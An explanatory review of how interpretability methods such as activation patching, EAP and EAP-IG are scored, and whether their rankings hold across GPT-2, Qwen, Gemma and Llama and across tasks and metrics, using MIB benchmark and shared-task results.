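# Whether rankings of interpretability methods stay stable across models and tasks

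## What does it mean to rank interpretability methods, and when is a ranking stable?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A language model, for instance, is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants are set automatically during training, and the people who trained it usually cannot identify the part that recalls a fact or chooses a pronoun. An interpretability method is a procedure for finding such a part or working out what it computes. Researchers hope to use that knowledge to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs and to correct its errors by changing the parts that cause them.

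Researchers compare interpretability methods by running several on the same model and task and ranking them by score. Most comparisons are narrow. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that papers on finding circuits tend to test on one or two tasks and one or two models. Anyone who uses the top-ranked method on another model assumes that the ranking still holds there. Ranking stability is the degree to which a ranking stays the same when the model, task, metric or training procedure changes.

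### The families of methods

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

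Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, the subset of a model's components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that accounts for its behaviour on one task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards but still often used for experiments.

A model may also represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, spread over hundreds of numbers rather than located in one component. Feature-finding methods look for such directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few learned features, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is supervised. The researcher names a variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question,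 and the method learns which directions encode it.

Steering methods change a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, for example by adding a fixed vector that makes its answers more polite. A good method shifts the intended behaviour without damaging the text in other ways.

Input attribution scores parts of the input rather than parts of the model. For an image classifier, the result is a heatmap over the pixels in which the brightest areas mattered most to the prediction.

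Auditors use auditing tools to check whether a whole model has some hidden property, such as an undisclosed rule behind its decisions. White-box tools read or change the model's internals, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs. Researchers test both kinds on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property.

### Patching, worked through on one sentence

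In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They named this task indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved in three steps, by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. They found 26 attention heads that together carry out roughly this procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others use that signal to shift attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

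Activation patching is the standard way of finding heads like these. It needs a counterfactual, a second sentence that differs from the original in one chosen detail. Mueller and colleagues replace the repeated name with a third one, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". Mary and John now each occur once, so little in the sentence favors either name, and the logit difference falls to about zero.

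1. Run the model on the counterfactual and store every activation.
2. Run it on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the original again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the stored value and let all later layers recompute.

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0 in the last run, that component has an effect of −1.5. A component that doesn't use the repeated name has an effect near zero, even if it does a lot of processing for grammar or spelling. Repeating the last step for each component shows which ones matter.

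Activations can also be patched from the original into the counterfactual. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes patching in this direction and scales the result so that 0 is the counterfactual's performance and 1 is full recovery. This shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour, whereas patching the counterfactual into the original shows which components the behaviour needs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two components that can each produce the behaviour alone. Damaging one has no effect because the other still works, so a search by damage misses both. A search by restoration finds both, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

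The results of even exact patching also depend on the choice of counterfactual, because patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing the second "John" with a third name reveals the components that detect a duplicated name. Replacing it with "Mary" makes John the right answer and reveals the components that track which name is the indirect object and where it stands. Zhang and Nanda tried two ways of corrupting the repeated name in GPT-2 small. With probability as the metric, swapping in the other name identified three of the four attention-redirecting heads and neither of the two main duplicate detectors. Random noise identified two of those four heads and one of the two detectors.

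Its other drawback is cost. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) puts it at one separate intervention per component for every prompt, which becomes impractical for a large model with many edges. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast substitute, estimates all the effects at once. If $a$ is a component's activation on the original sentence, $a'$ its activation on the counterfactual and $m$ the logit difference, the estimate is

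$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The estimated effect is the amount by which the activation would change, multiplied by the slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation. One backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training, gives the slopes for all components at once, and two forward passes give the activations. For GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times when patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt. The method is called edge attribution patching (EAP) when applied to edges and node attribution patching (NAP) when applied to nodes.

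The gradient method is faster, but it relies on the slope at one point, which describes a curve only near that point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) therefore treats the result of activation patching as the true effect and the gradient result as a first-order estimate whose error researchers can study.

Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. Suppose a head's activation is a single number, 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual, and the logit difference rises by 3 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Exact patching finds an effect of −3. Attribution patching uses the slope at 2, which is zero, so it estimates no effect. The average slope from 0 to 2 is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives −3 again. In practice, researchers sample only a handful of points. Five evenly spaced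 points from 0.4 to 2 give −2.4 here. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, is based on this idea and also uses five steps, but it blends the two sentences at the input and runs the model to compute the activations in between.

### Why a score stands in for the truth

The true circuit is unknown for nearly every real model and task, so these methods usually can't be scored by counting how many of its edges each one finds and how many false ones it adds. Mueller and colleagues get around this in one case by training a model to implement an IOI circuit that they had specified beforehand, but such a model may not resemble one that learned from ordinary text. Another option is to use the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand as the reference. Hanna and colleagues tested that idea and advise against it because circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both shared most of their nodes with reference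 circuits, yet the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better.

Reproducing the behaviour is what researchers mostly measure instead. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit does what the full model does when everything outside the circuit is switched off, typically by replacing it with activations from the counterfactual. In the version that Mueller and colleagues use,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

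where $m(N)$ is the full model's score on the task, $m(C)$ the score with only the circuit left running, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every component replaced. For IOI the score $m$ is the logit difference. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and a value of 1 that it matches the full model. The circuit of Wang and colleagues fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56. If the empty circuit scores about zero, as it should when neither name is favoured, $f$ is 3.10 divided by 3.56, or 0.87. Larger circuits generally score higher, so Mueller and colleagues take $f$ over many circuit sizes and condense the results into two scores, CPR and CMD.

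Faithfulness is a proxy, and a wrong explanation can satisfy it. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either is enough, a method that finds only one can score perfectly while missing half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they switched off all the heads that copy the right name, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without those backups scored about as well on faithfulness as their full one. Even the full circuit failed their hardest check. After they removed certain sets of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

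The other families have their own proxies. For feature finding, Mueller and colleagues copy the supposed feature from one input into another and count how often the output changes as it should if the feature carries the variable. For image attribution, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, delete pixels in order of their supposed importance and record how fast the classifier's accuracy falls. If the heatmap is right, accuracy should fall quickly when the brightest pixels are deleted first and slowly when the dimmest are.

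A ranking of interpretability methods orders them by a proxy for how well they find the mechanism. When the order changes between two models, a method may have become worse at finding the mechanism, or the proxy may have become worse at detecting a good answer. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Three things that people call stability

A method may give different answers when it is run twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for the EAP family by redrawing the example sentences 100 times and by changing settings such as how scores are averaged over examples. They measured the similarity of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that occur in either. Small changes often produced very different circuits. This is a serious problem for anyone interpreting individual edges,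 but it does not show which method is better. A method could return a new circuit on every run, each with a faithfulness of about 0.9, and still rank above a method that returns the same circuit every time with a faithfulness of 0.7.

Whether two models share a mechanism is a separate question. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five things this could mean: components in the two models may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits, is a claim about shared mechanisms and bears on rankings only indirectly. Even if two models both solve IOI by detecting the duplicated name, a gradient estimate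 could be accurate in one and poor in the other, which would be enough to reorder the methods.

A ranking of interpretability methods is stable if the methods keep the same order when the setting, such as the model or task, changes. For example, if EAP-IG beats EAP in GPT-2 small, it should also beat EAP in a model from another family. Duan and colleagues tested the stability of rankings of eight attribution methods across six image-classifier architectures and four datasets. The rankings often differed between settings, but they stayed very consistent between checkpoints, the snapshots saved during a single training run.

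*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) ranks ways to train model organisms by how readily interpretability tools could read the resulting models. It reports that switching the base model from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed this ranking. The comparison does not measure whether one tool overtakes another, so it is not evidence on whether rankings of interpretability methods are stable. The paper's advice to test a technique on further base models before relying on it is still sensible.

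### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The usual measure of how alike two orderings are is Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ (rho). For $n$ methods without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s rank in one ordering and its rank in the other. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. The same number can compare orderings of anything. For a sense of what a low value looks like, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports 0.097 between exact patching effects and their gradient estimates in one robot-control model.

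Now suppose that four methods have the following ranks in two models.

| Method | Rank in model 1 | Rank in model 2 | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. That looks like strong agreement, even though the winner has changed. If C and D had swapped places instead, $\rho$ would also have been 0.8, but the winner would have stayed the same. With only four methods, 0.8 is also weak evidence that two rankings are related. Four of the 24 possible orders give a value of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated rankings would reach it one time in six. In a longer list, swapping only the top two methods lowers $\rho$ even less. With ten methods, $\rho$ is still 0.99 after the swap.

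Kendall's tau is a common alternative. It is the number of method pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example, that is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favors tau when individual swaps matter and rho for the overall trend. Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list.

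For that reason it helps to distinguish between keeping the winner, keeping the tiers (the same methods in the leading group and the same ones at the bottom) and keeping the full order. *Pando* (2026), a test of tools for working out how a model makes its decisions, scored nine tools by accuracy on held-out cases in three scenarios, concerning cars, movies and policies. The same three tools took the first three places in the same order each time, and the same tool came last, but the five in between changed places. For example, the tool in fourth place for cars was seventh for policies. Spearman's rho between the car and policy rankings works out at 0.75, which is lower than in the example above, even though the winner changed in that example.

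The reshuffling in *Pando* probably means little, because the five middle tools lay within about two points of each other in both scenarios and the 90% confidence interval on each score was roughly four points either way. The winner's lead in the movie scenario calls for the same caution, since it was only 0.7 points. For most practical purposes, the tiers matter more than the full order. Someone choosing a single tool needs the winner or something close to it, and someone drawing up a shortlist needs to know which tools to leave out.

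### What can change between two rankings

A ranking can change with the model's size, family (such as GPT-2, Llama, Gemma or Qwen), checkpoint or training procedure, or with the task or metric. Some of these factors are easy to vary alone. Two checkpoints from one run differ only in how long the model has trained. Méloux and colleagues compare Llama-3.2-1B with a version trained further to follow instructions, which isolates a change in training procedure. Scoring the same circuits by both CMD and CPR changes only the metric.

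The effect of model size is harder to isolate. The models in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion, but these two also differ in family and training data, so a change in ranking between them cannot be attributed to size. Tasks also limit the comparison, because a circuit for a task is of little interest in a model that cannot do the task. On the benchmark's test sets, GPT-2 Small gets 92% of IOI sentences right, but only 6% of four-option questions about the colour of an object and none of the addition problems. Researchers have most often compared circuit methods on GPT-2 Small, but it can supply a ranking only for easy tasks.

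## Does the method that best finds circuits in GPT-2 stay best in larger models?

The method that best finds circuits in GPT-2 does not reliably stay best in larger models, though the group of methods near the top changes less than the winner does. Most of the evidence comes from the circuit track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, and from a 2025 competition that used it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the competition entries next to many of the benchmark's original scores, so readers can compare individual methods across models.

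### What the benchmark measures

The track has four tasks. IOI is the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. In Arithmetic, the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits. In multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), the model reads that, say, a box is brown and picks its colour from four options, which requires handling the format but no outside knowledge. ARC uses the same format for grade-school science questions and has an easy and a challenge version.

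The benchmark's four language models, from smallest to largest, are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues include a model on a task only if it answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, which leaves eleven combinations of model and task, counting the two versions of ARC separately. All four models qualify on IOI, but GPT-2 qualifies on no other task, so IOI is the only task on which the benchmark can compare GPT-2 with larger models.

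A circuit method gives each edge or node an importance score. The benchmark uses these scores to build nine circuits, which keep between 0.1% and 50% of the model, and measures the faithfulness of each. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so a method that selects whole attention heads reaches the size limit much faster than one that selects single edges.

Two scores condense the nine results. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, then

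$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

and a sum over the nine sizes approximates each integral. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve. CMD is the area between that curve and a flat line at 1, where a circuit would match the full model exactly.

CPR and CMD can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components make the right answer less likely, so a circuit without them favours that answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose a method's circuits at three equally weighted sizes have faithfulness 0.4, 1.6 and 1.0. CPR is 1.0, which looks perfect, but CMD is 0.4 because it counts both the shortfall at one size and the excess at another as errors. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

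Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark's code also builds different circuits for CPR and CMD. It prefers edges with high positive scores for CPR but uses absolute values for CMD, so the CMD circuits can also include edges with strongly negative scores. A method can therefore rank differently on the two metrics because its negative scores are poor, even if its positive scores are good.

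### From first place to ninth

Exact edge activation patching shows the clearest reversal. On IOI, it has the best CMD in GPT-2 (0.02), but in Qwen it scores 0.49, not very far from the 0.72 of a randomly chosen circuit. This is surprising because the EAP family only approximates what exact patching measures directly.

To see how much this one method affects the agreement between the two models, we can rank all ten non-random methods that Mueller and colleagues ran. Three are versions of EAP that differ in what replaces an activation: its counterfactual value, its average, or a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible ("optimal ablation"). Two are versions of EAP-IG, which blend either the two sentences at the input or the activations directly. NAP and NAP-IG are the corresponding methods for nodes. Information flow routes trace how much each edge contributes to the component it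 feeds, and uniform gradient sampling uses optimisation to choose which edges to keep. Tied methods each receive the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Method | Rank in GPT-2 | Rank in Qwen | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 1 | 9 | 64 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 3.5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 3.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| EAP (counterfactual) | 3.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
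| NAP-IG | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| EAP (mean) | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| EAP (optimal ablation) | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| NAP | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Information flow routes | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 85, and exact patching alone contributes 64. Because there are ties, Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks, which is 0.47. If exact patching is removed and the other nine methods are ranked again, rho rises to 0.89. The CMD rankings for the two models are therefore quite similar, except for exact patching, which ranked first in GPT-2.

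Both values of rho are imprecise because the scores are rounded. Four methods tie at 0.03 in GPT-2. Depending on how more decimals would order them, rho lies between 0.39 and 0.52 with exact patching, and between 0.77 and 0.93 without it. IOI in GPT-2 is also too easy to separate the top five methods, which score within about 0.01 of one another. In Qwen, the same five range from 0.01 to 0.49, with counterfactual EAP at 0.15.

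Mueller and colleagues suggest that part of the reversal arose because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it takes so much compute. A few unusual prompts could then have distorted its scores. There may also be a more fundamental reason, which is that the effect of replacing one edge need not predict the effect of replacing thousands together. Nobody seems to have separated these explanations by running exact patching and EAP-IG on the same examples in Qwen.

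Exact patching is the lone outlier in an otherwise stable ranking by CMD, but not by CPR. Arad and colleagues list eight of the baseline methods by CPR. Exact patching ranks first of the eight in GPT-2 (2.30) and third in Qwen (1.21), while counterfactual EAP falls furthest, from fourth (1.20) to last (0.26). Rho between the two models is 0.56 for all eight methods and 0.45 without exact patching.

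Exact patching's decent CPR in Qwen also suggests that it finds useful edges there but gives large negative scores to the wrong edges, which would hurt only its CMD. This is a guess from two results, but building the CMD circuits from its positive edges alone could test it.

### Does size explain the changes?

Exact patching, EAP with optimal ablation, and uniform gradient sampling have no scores for Gemma or Llama. Six methods have a CPR score on IOI for all four models.

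| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| EAP (counterfactual) | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| NAP-IG | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| EAP (mean) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| NAP | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Rho with GPT-2 | – | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

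GPT-2's ranking agrees least with Qwen's, although Qwen is the next smallest model. If rankings drifted steadily with size, GPT-2 would agree most with Qwen and least with Llama, which has nearly seventy times as many parameters as GPT-2. Something about Qwen other than its size seems to matter, perhaps its training data or architecture, but six methods and one task are too few to identify it. The two EAP-IG methods take the first two places in every model, with a tie in Qwen, so choosing EAP-IG-inputs from the GPT-2 results would have worked well in the other three models.

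EAP-IG-inputs also does well on the other tasks. It has the best or joint-best CPR in seven of the eleven combinations and never ranks below third among the baselines that Arad and colleagues list. On CMD, it comes within 0.01 of the best EAP variant in eight combinations. Node methods and information flow routes mostly do worse on CMD. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to include information flow routes in a combined method but dropped them because the results were clearly weaker than those of EAP-IG-inputs.

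The exceptions are worth attention because they fall largely in the biggest model. These are the CMD scores of the three strongest EAP variants in Llama, where lower is better:

| Task in Llama-3.1 8B | EAP (counterfactual) | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
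| ARC Challenge | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

In Llama, plain EAP, which needs the least compute of the three methods, has the best or joint-best CMD on all three multiple-choice tasks. EAP-IG-activations, which had the best CMD in Qwen on both IOI and MCQA, comes last by a wide margin on both versions of ARC. A researcher who chose a method based on results from small models would have picked the worst of the three for science questions in Llama. By CPR, however, EAP-IG-inputs still beats plain EAP on ARC Easy (1.04 against 0.80) and ARC Challenge (0.98 against 0.82), so whether the top-ranked method changes depends on whether overshooting counts as a fault.

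### Changing the task within one model

The ranking can change between tasks even within one model. In Llama, NAP-IG has a CPR of 1.87 on MCQA, far ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 1.05. On ARC Easy, NAP-IG scores 0.26, while EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.04. Both tasks ask for one letter out of four, so a researcher might well have treated them as near-duplicates.

For the six methods in the IOI table, rho between the MCQA and ARC Easy rankings in Llama is −0.41, which is lower agreement than between GPT-2 and any of the larger models on IOI. The four edge methods keep the same order on both tasks, with EAP-IG-inputs first, then counterfactual EAP, EAP-IG-activations and mean EAP. The rankings differ because both node methods move from the top of the list to the bottom.

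The low score on ARC Easy is about what a random circuit would get. Random selection has a CMD of 0.74 there, which corresponds to a CPR of 0.26 (one minus the CMD) if the circuit never overshoots the full model. The high CPR of 1.87 on MCQA means that the node circuits preferred the right answer, on average, almost twice as strongly as the full model did. They may contain the components that help with the task, but they do not reproduce the model's behavior. The MCQA test set also has only 50 questions, compared with 1,188 for ARC Easy.

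The comparison comes out differently in Gemma, where NAP-IG is slightly ahead of EAP-IG-inputs on MCQA (1.71 against 1.64) and the two tie at 1.53 on ARC Easy. So ARC alone does not explain why the node methods collapse in Llama, and one would not have predicted that collapse from the smaller model.

### A model whose circuit is known

The benchmark's model with a known IOI circuit comes from InterpBench, a collection of networks trained to contain specified circuits. On this model, the benchmark scores each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen edge in the circuit a higher importance than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

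Arad and colleagues report scores for five EAP variants on this test. EAP-IG-activations leads with 0.81, followed by EAP with mean replacement (0.78), EAP with optimal ablation (0.77), counterfactual EAP (0.73) and EAP-IG-inputs (0.71). On IOI in GPT-2, counterfactual EAP and both versions of EAP-IG have a CMD of 0.03, while the mean and optimal-ablation variants score about 0.30. The rank correlation (rho) between these two five-method rankings is −0.22. EAP-IG-inputs, the safest choice by faithfulness, is the worst of the five at recovering the known circuit.

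This shouldn't count too heavily against EAP-IG-inputs, because the five scores lie within 0.10 of one another and the comparison changes both the model and the metric. The benchmark also measures faithfulness by always replacing the rest of the model with counterfactual activations, whereas some variants are designed to estimate the effect of average or constant activations. Those variants could have poor CMD scores for that reason alone.

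### What the 2025 competition added

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. Their methods beat the baselines in several cases, but a method that beats a baseline in one model can easily do worse than it in another.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how to choose edges from them. The benchmark's standard procedure is greedy. It starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that feed the components it has already chosen. One of their changes, bootstrapping, rescores every edge on ten resamples of the training data and drops the edges whose sign is uncertain. On the validation sets, it had these effects on CMD:

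| Edge selection | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Qwen, MCQA | Gemma, MCQA | Gemma, ARC Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.140 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
| With bootstrapping | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.326 | 0.091 | 0.049 |

Whether bootstrapping carries over from one model to another depends on the score. It made the error on IOI eleven times as large in Qwen but reduced it by more than a third in Gemma. The error on MCQA also rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma, so the model seems to matter more than the task here. By CPR, bootstrapping helped in all six columns, although the gain for MCQA in Qwen was tiny (1.242 to 1.255).

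A second change sets a minimum share of positive edges in the circuit. When Nikankin and colleagues combined it with the optimised selection described below, shares of 0.6 or more worked best in GPT-2 and Qwen. Lower shares worked better in Gemma on IOI and MCQA, and the setting made no difference on ARC Easy. They chose the value separately for each model and task, which is reasonable in a competition, but it means the entry's rank reflects both the method and its tuning. Using the GPT-2 setting in Gemma would give a worse result than the leaderboard suggests.

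The last change Nikankin and colleagues make is to replace the greedy procedure with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score for a given size. It found sets with much higher totals, but they were hardly more faithful. They conclude that the importance scores themselves are probably inaccurate. On the public test sets, the version they chose for CMD beat the greedy baseline in all three combinations with GPT-2 or Qwen, but lost to it in two of the three with Gemma.

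In Arad and colleagues' table of final scores, the team's entry matches or beats EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in every model. On MCQA in Llama, however, the ranking depends on the metric. The team's entry has a better CPR than EAP-IG-inputs (1.22 against 1.05) but a worse CMD (0.45 against 0.14).

Mondorf and colleagues combined methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Their hybrid averages the edge-pruning scores with the other three sets. On the private test sets, the hybrid had the highest CPR in all three combinations of task and model they tried: 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2, 1.88 for IOI in Qwen and 1.19 for MCQA in Qwen.

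The simpler ensembles were less consistent. Parallel averaging raised CPR on IOI in both models, from 1.89 to 2.11 in GPT-2 and from 1.73 to 1.88 in Qwen, but on MCQA it lowered CPR from 1.15 to 0.79. An average over several methods should depend less on the weaknesses of any one of them, and the hybrid's three wins fit that idea. But the combinations were tested only on the two smallest models in the benchmark, and Mondorf and colleagues tuned edge pruning separately for each. They say it is unclear how well the strategy generalises.

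The hybrid's gains in CMD are also smaller than they appear in the competition's summary table, which lists scores on MCQA in Qwen of 0.04 for the hybrid and 0.08 for EAP-IG-inputs, the baseline. The entries' scores are from the private test set, but the baseline figure is identical to the one Mueller and colleagues obtained on the public set. In the private-set comparison by Mondorf and colleagues, EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.05. Averaged over the three combinations, it and the hybrid both score 0.03.

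The third entry repeats the pattern of exact patching. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores whole paths from the input to the output by removing the effect of one path at a time. On IOI, the method ties for the best CMD in GPT-2 with 0.02 but scores 0.57 in Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs gets 0.02. Its CPR falls from 2.24 in GPT-2 to 0.35 in Qwen. The summary table also lists a CMD of 0.54 for arithmetic in Llama, but this is almost certainly a misplaced entry for MCQA in Qwen, because the CPR table has the method's third result under MCQA in Qwen and the abstract of their *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper mentions only GPT-2 and Qwen.

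Two methods that intervene on the model directly, instead of estimating from gradients, both lead in GPT-2 but do badly in Qwen by CMD. Although these are only two cases, they weaken the idea that exact patching failed in Qwen only because of an unlucky sample. They are also a good reason not to choose a compute-heavy method because of its GPT-2 score.

### Methods that drop out as models grow

Which methods can be ranked on large models depends on how much compute they need. Even in GPT-2 Small, exact edge patching on a thousand examples takes more than 32 million runs, one for each edge and example. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads to GPT-2 Small's 144. Because edges connect pairs of components, their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so Llama has about fifty times as many edges, and each run takes far more compute.

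Integer linear programming scales poorly with the number of edges, so Nikankin and colleagues restricted their main experiments to the three smaller models. Edge pruning needs a training run for each model and task, which took 1,000 steps in the version that Mondorf and colleagues used. The rankings for Gemma and Llama therefore mostly compare gradient methods that need little compute. They show that EAP-IG beats most of the alternatives that were practical to run, but not whether it is the best way to find circuits in those models.

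ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method to have lost ground because of its running time. It tests the model's edges one at a time, with a separate run for each, and removes those that barely affect the task score. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared it with five other methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. ACDC took 3,322 seconds, while the others took between 25 and 140. It also had the lowest faithfulness, but Seth and colleagues attribute this to their protocol, which makes every method fill a fixed budget of nodes. The number of edges ACDC keeps is not normally fixed in advance.

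In their comparison, the ranking also changed considerably while the model and task stayed the same. The circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP all scored a perfect 1.00 when counterfactual activations replaced the rest of the model, but 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when zeros replaced it. Contextual decomposition, which needs no gradients, came first in the test with zeros, scoring 1.00, although none of its top 15 components were among the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Rho between the two rankings of the six methods is only 0.21. Each score comes from a single random seed, so the exact rho means little, but the spread among the three gradient methods is too large to ignore.

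### Newer methods, mostly in one model at a time

*EAP-GP* is one of several recent methods that aim to fix known faults of EAP-IG. It follows an adaptive path between the two inputs to avoid saturated regions, where the slope is close to zero. In Seth and colleagues' GPT-2 test, it recovered slightly more of the known IOI heads than EAP-IG (67% vs. 60%) but scored much lower with the rest of the model set to zero.

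Relevance patching changes how the backward pass treats certain operations so that it can be used in place of integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests it on MIB's circuit track with three random seeds and all five task sets, which is more thorough than most introductions of a method. The test uses only Llama-3.1, so it can show whether the method's advantage holds across tasks, but not across models. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask over the model's components, runs its main experiments on GPT-2 and treats larger models as a separate question of scalability.

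*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) comes closer to a cross-model test. It compares a new method with EAP and EAP-IG-inputs in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Llama-3.2 1B and OPT-1.3B, and reports that CMD and CPR are comparable across them. EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.03 or less on IOI in all four models, which supports the view that it is dependable on that task and extends the evidence to the OPT family. But several methods have close to zero error on IOI, so the results again provide little evidence about how the methods rank or whether their ranking changes between models.

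Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on models from six families, from GPT-2 Small to the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2, using IOI and a year-comparison task. Its circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour in all twelve combinations of model and task when counterfactual activations replaced the rest of the model. When zeros were used instead, the IOI scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma-2 2B to 1.00 in Phi-2. They did not run competing methods in the same twelve settings, so another method might score higher than EAP-IG in Gemma. Their software library includes thirteen methods, but they had validated seven of them only on IOI in GPT-2, including relevance patching, exact edge patching and EAP-IG-activations, which had the best CMD in Qwen.

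## How much of a difference between circuit methods is noise?

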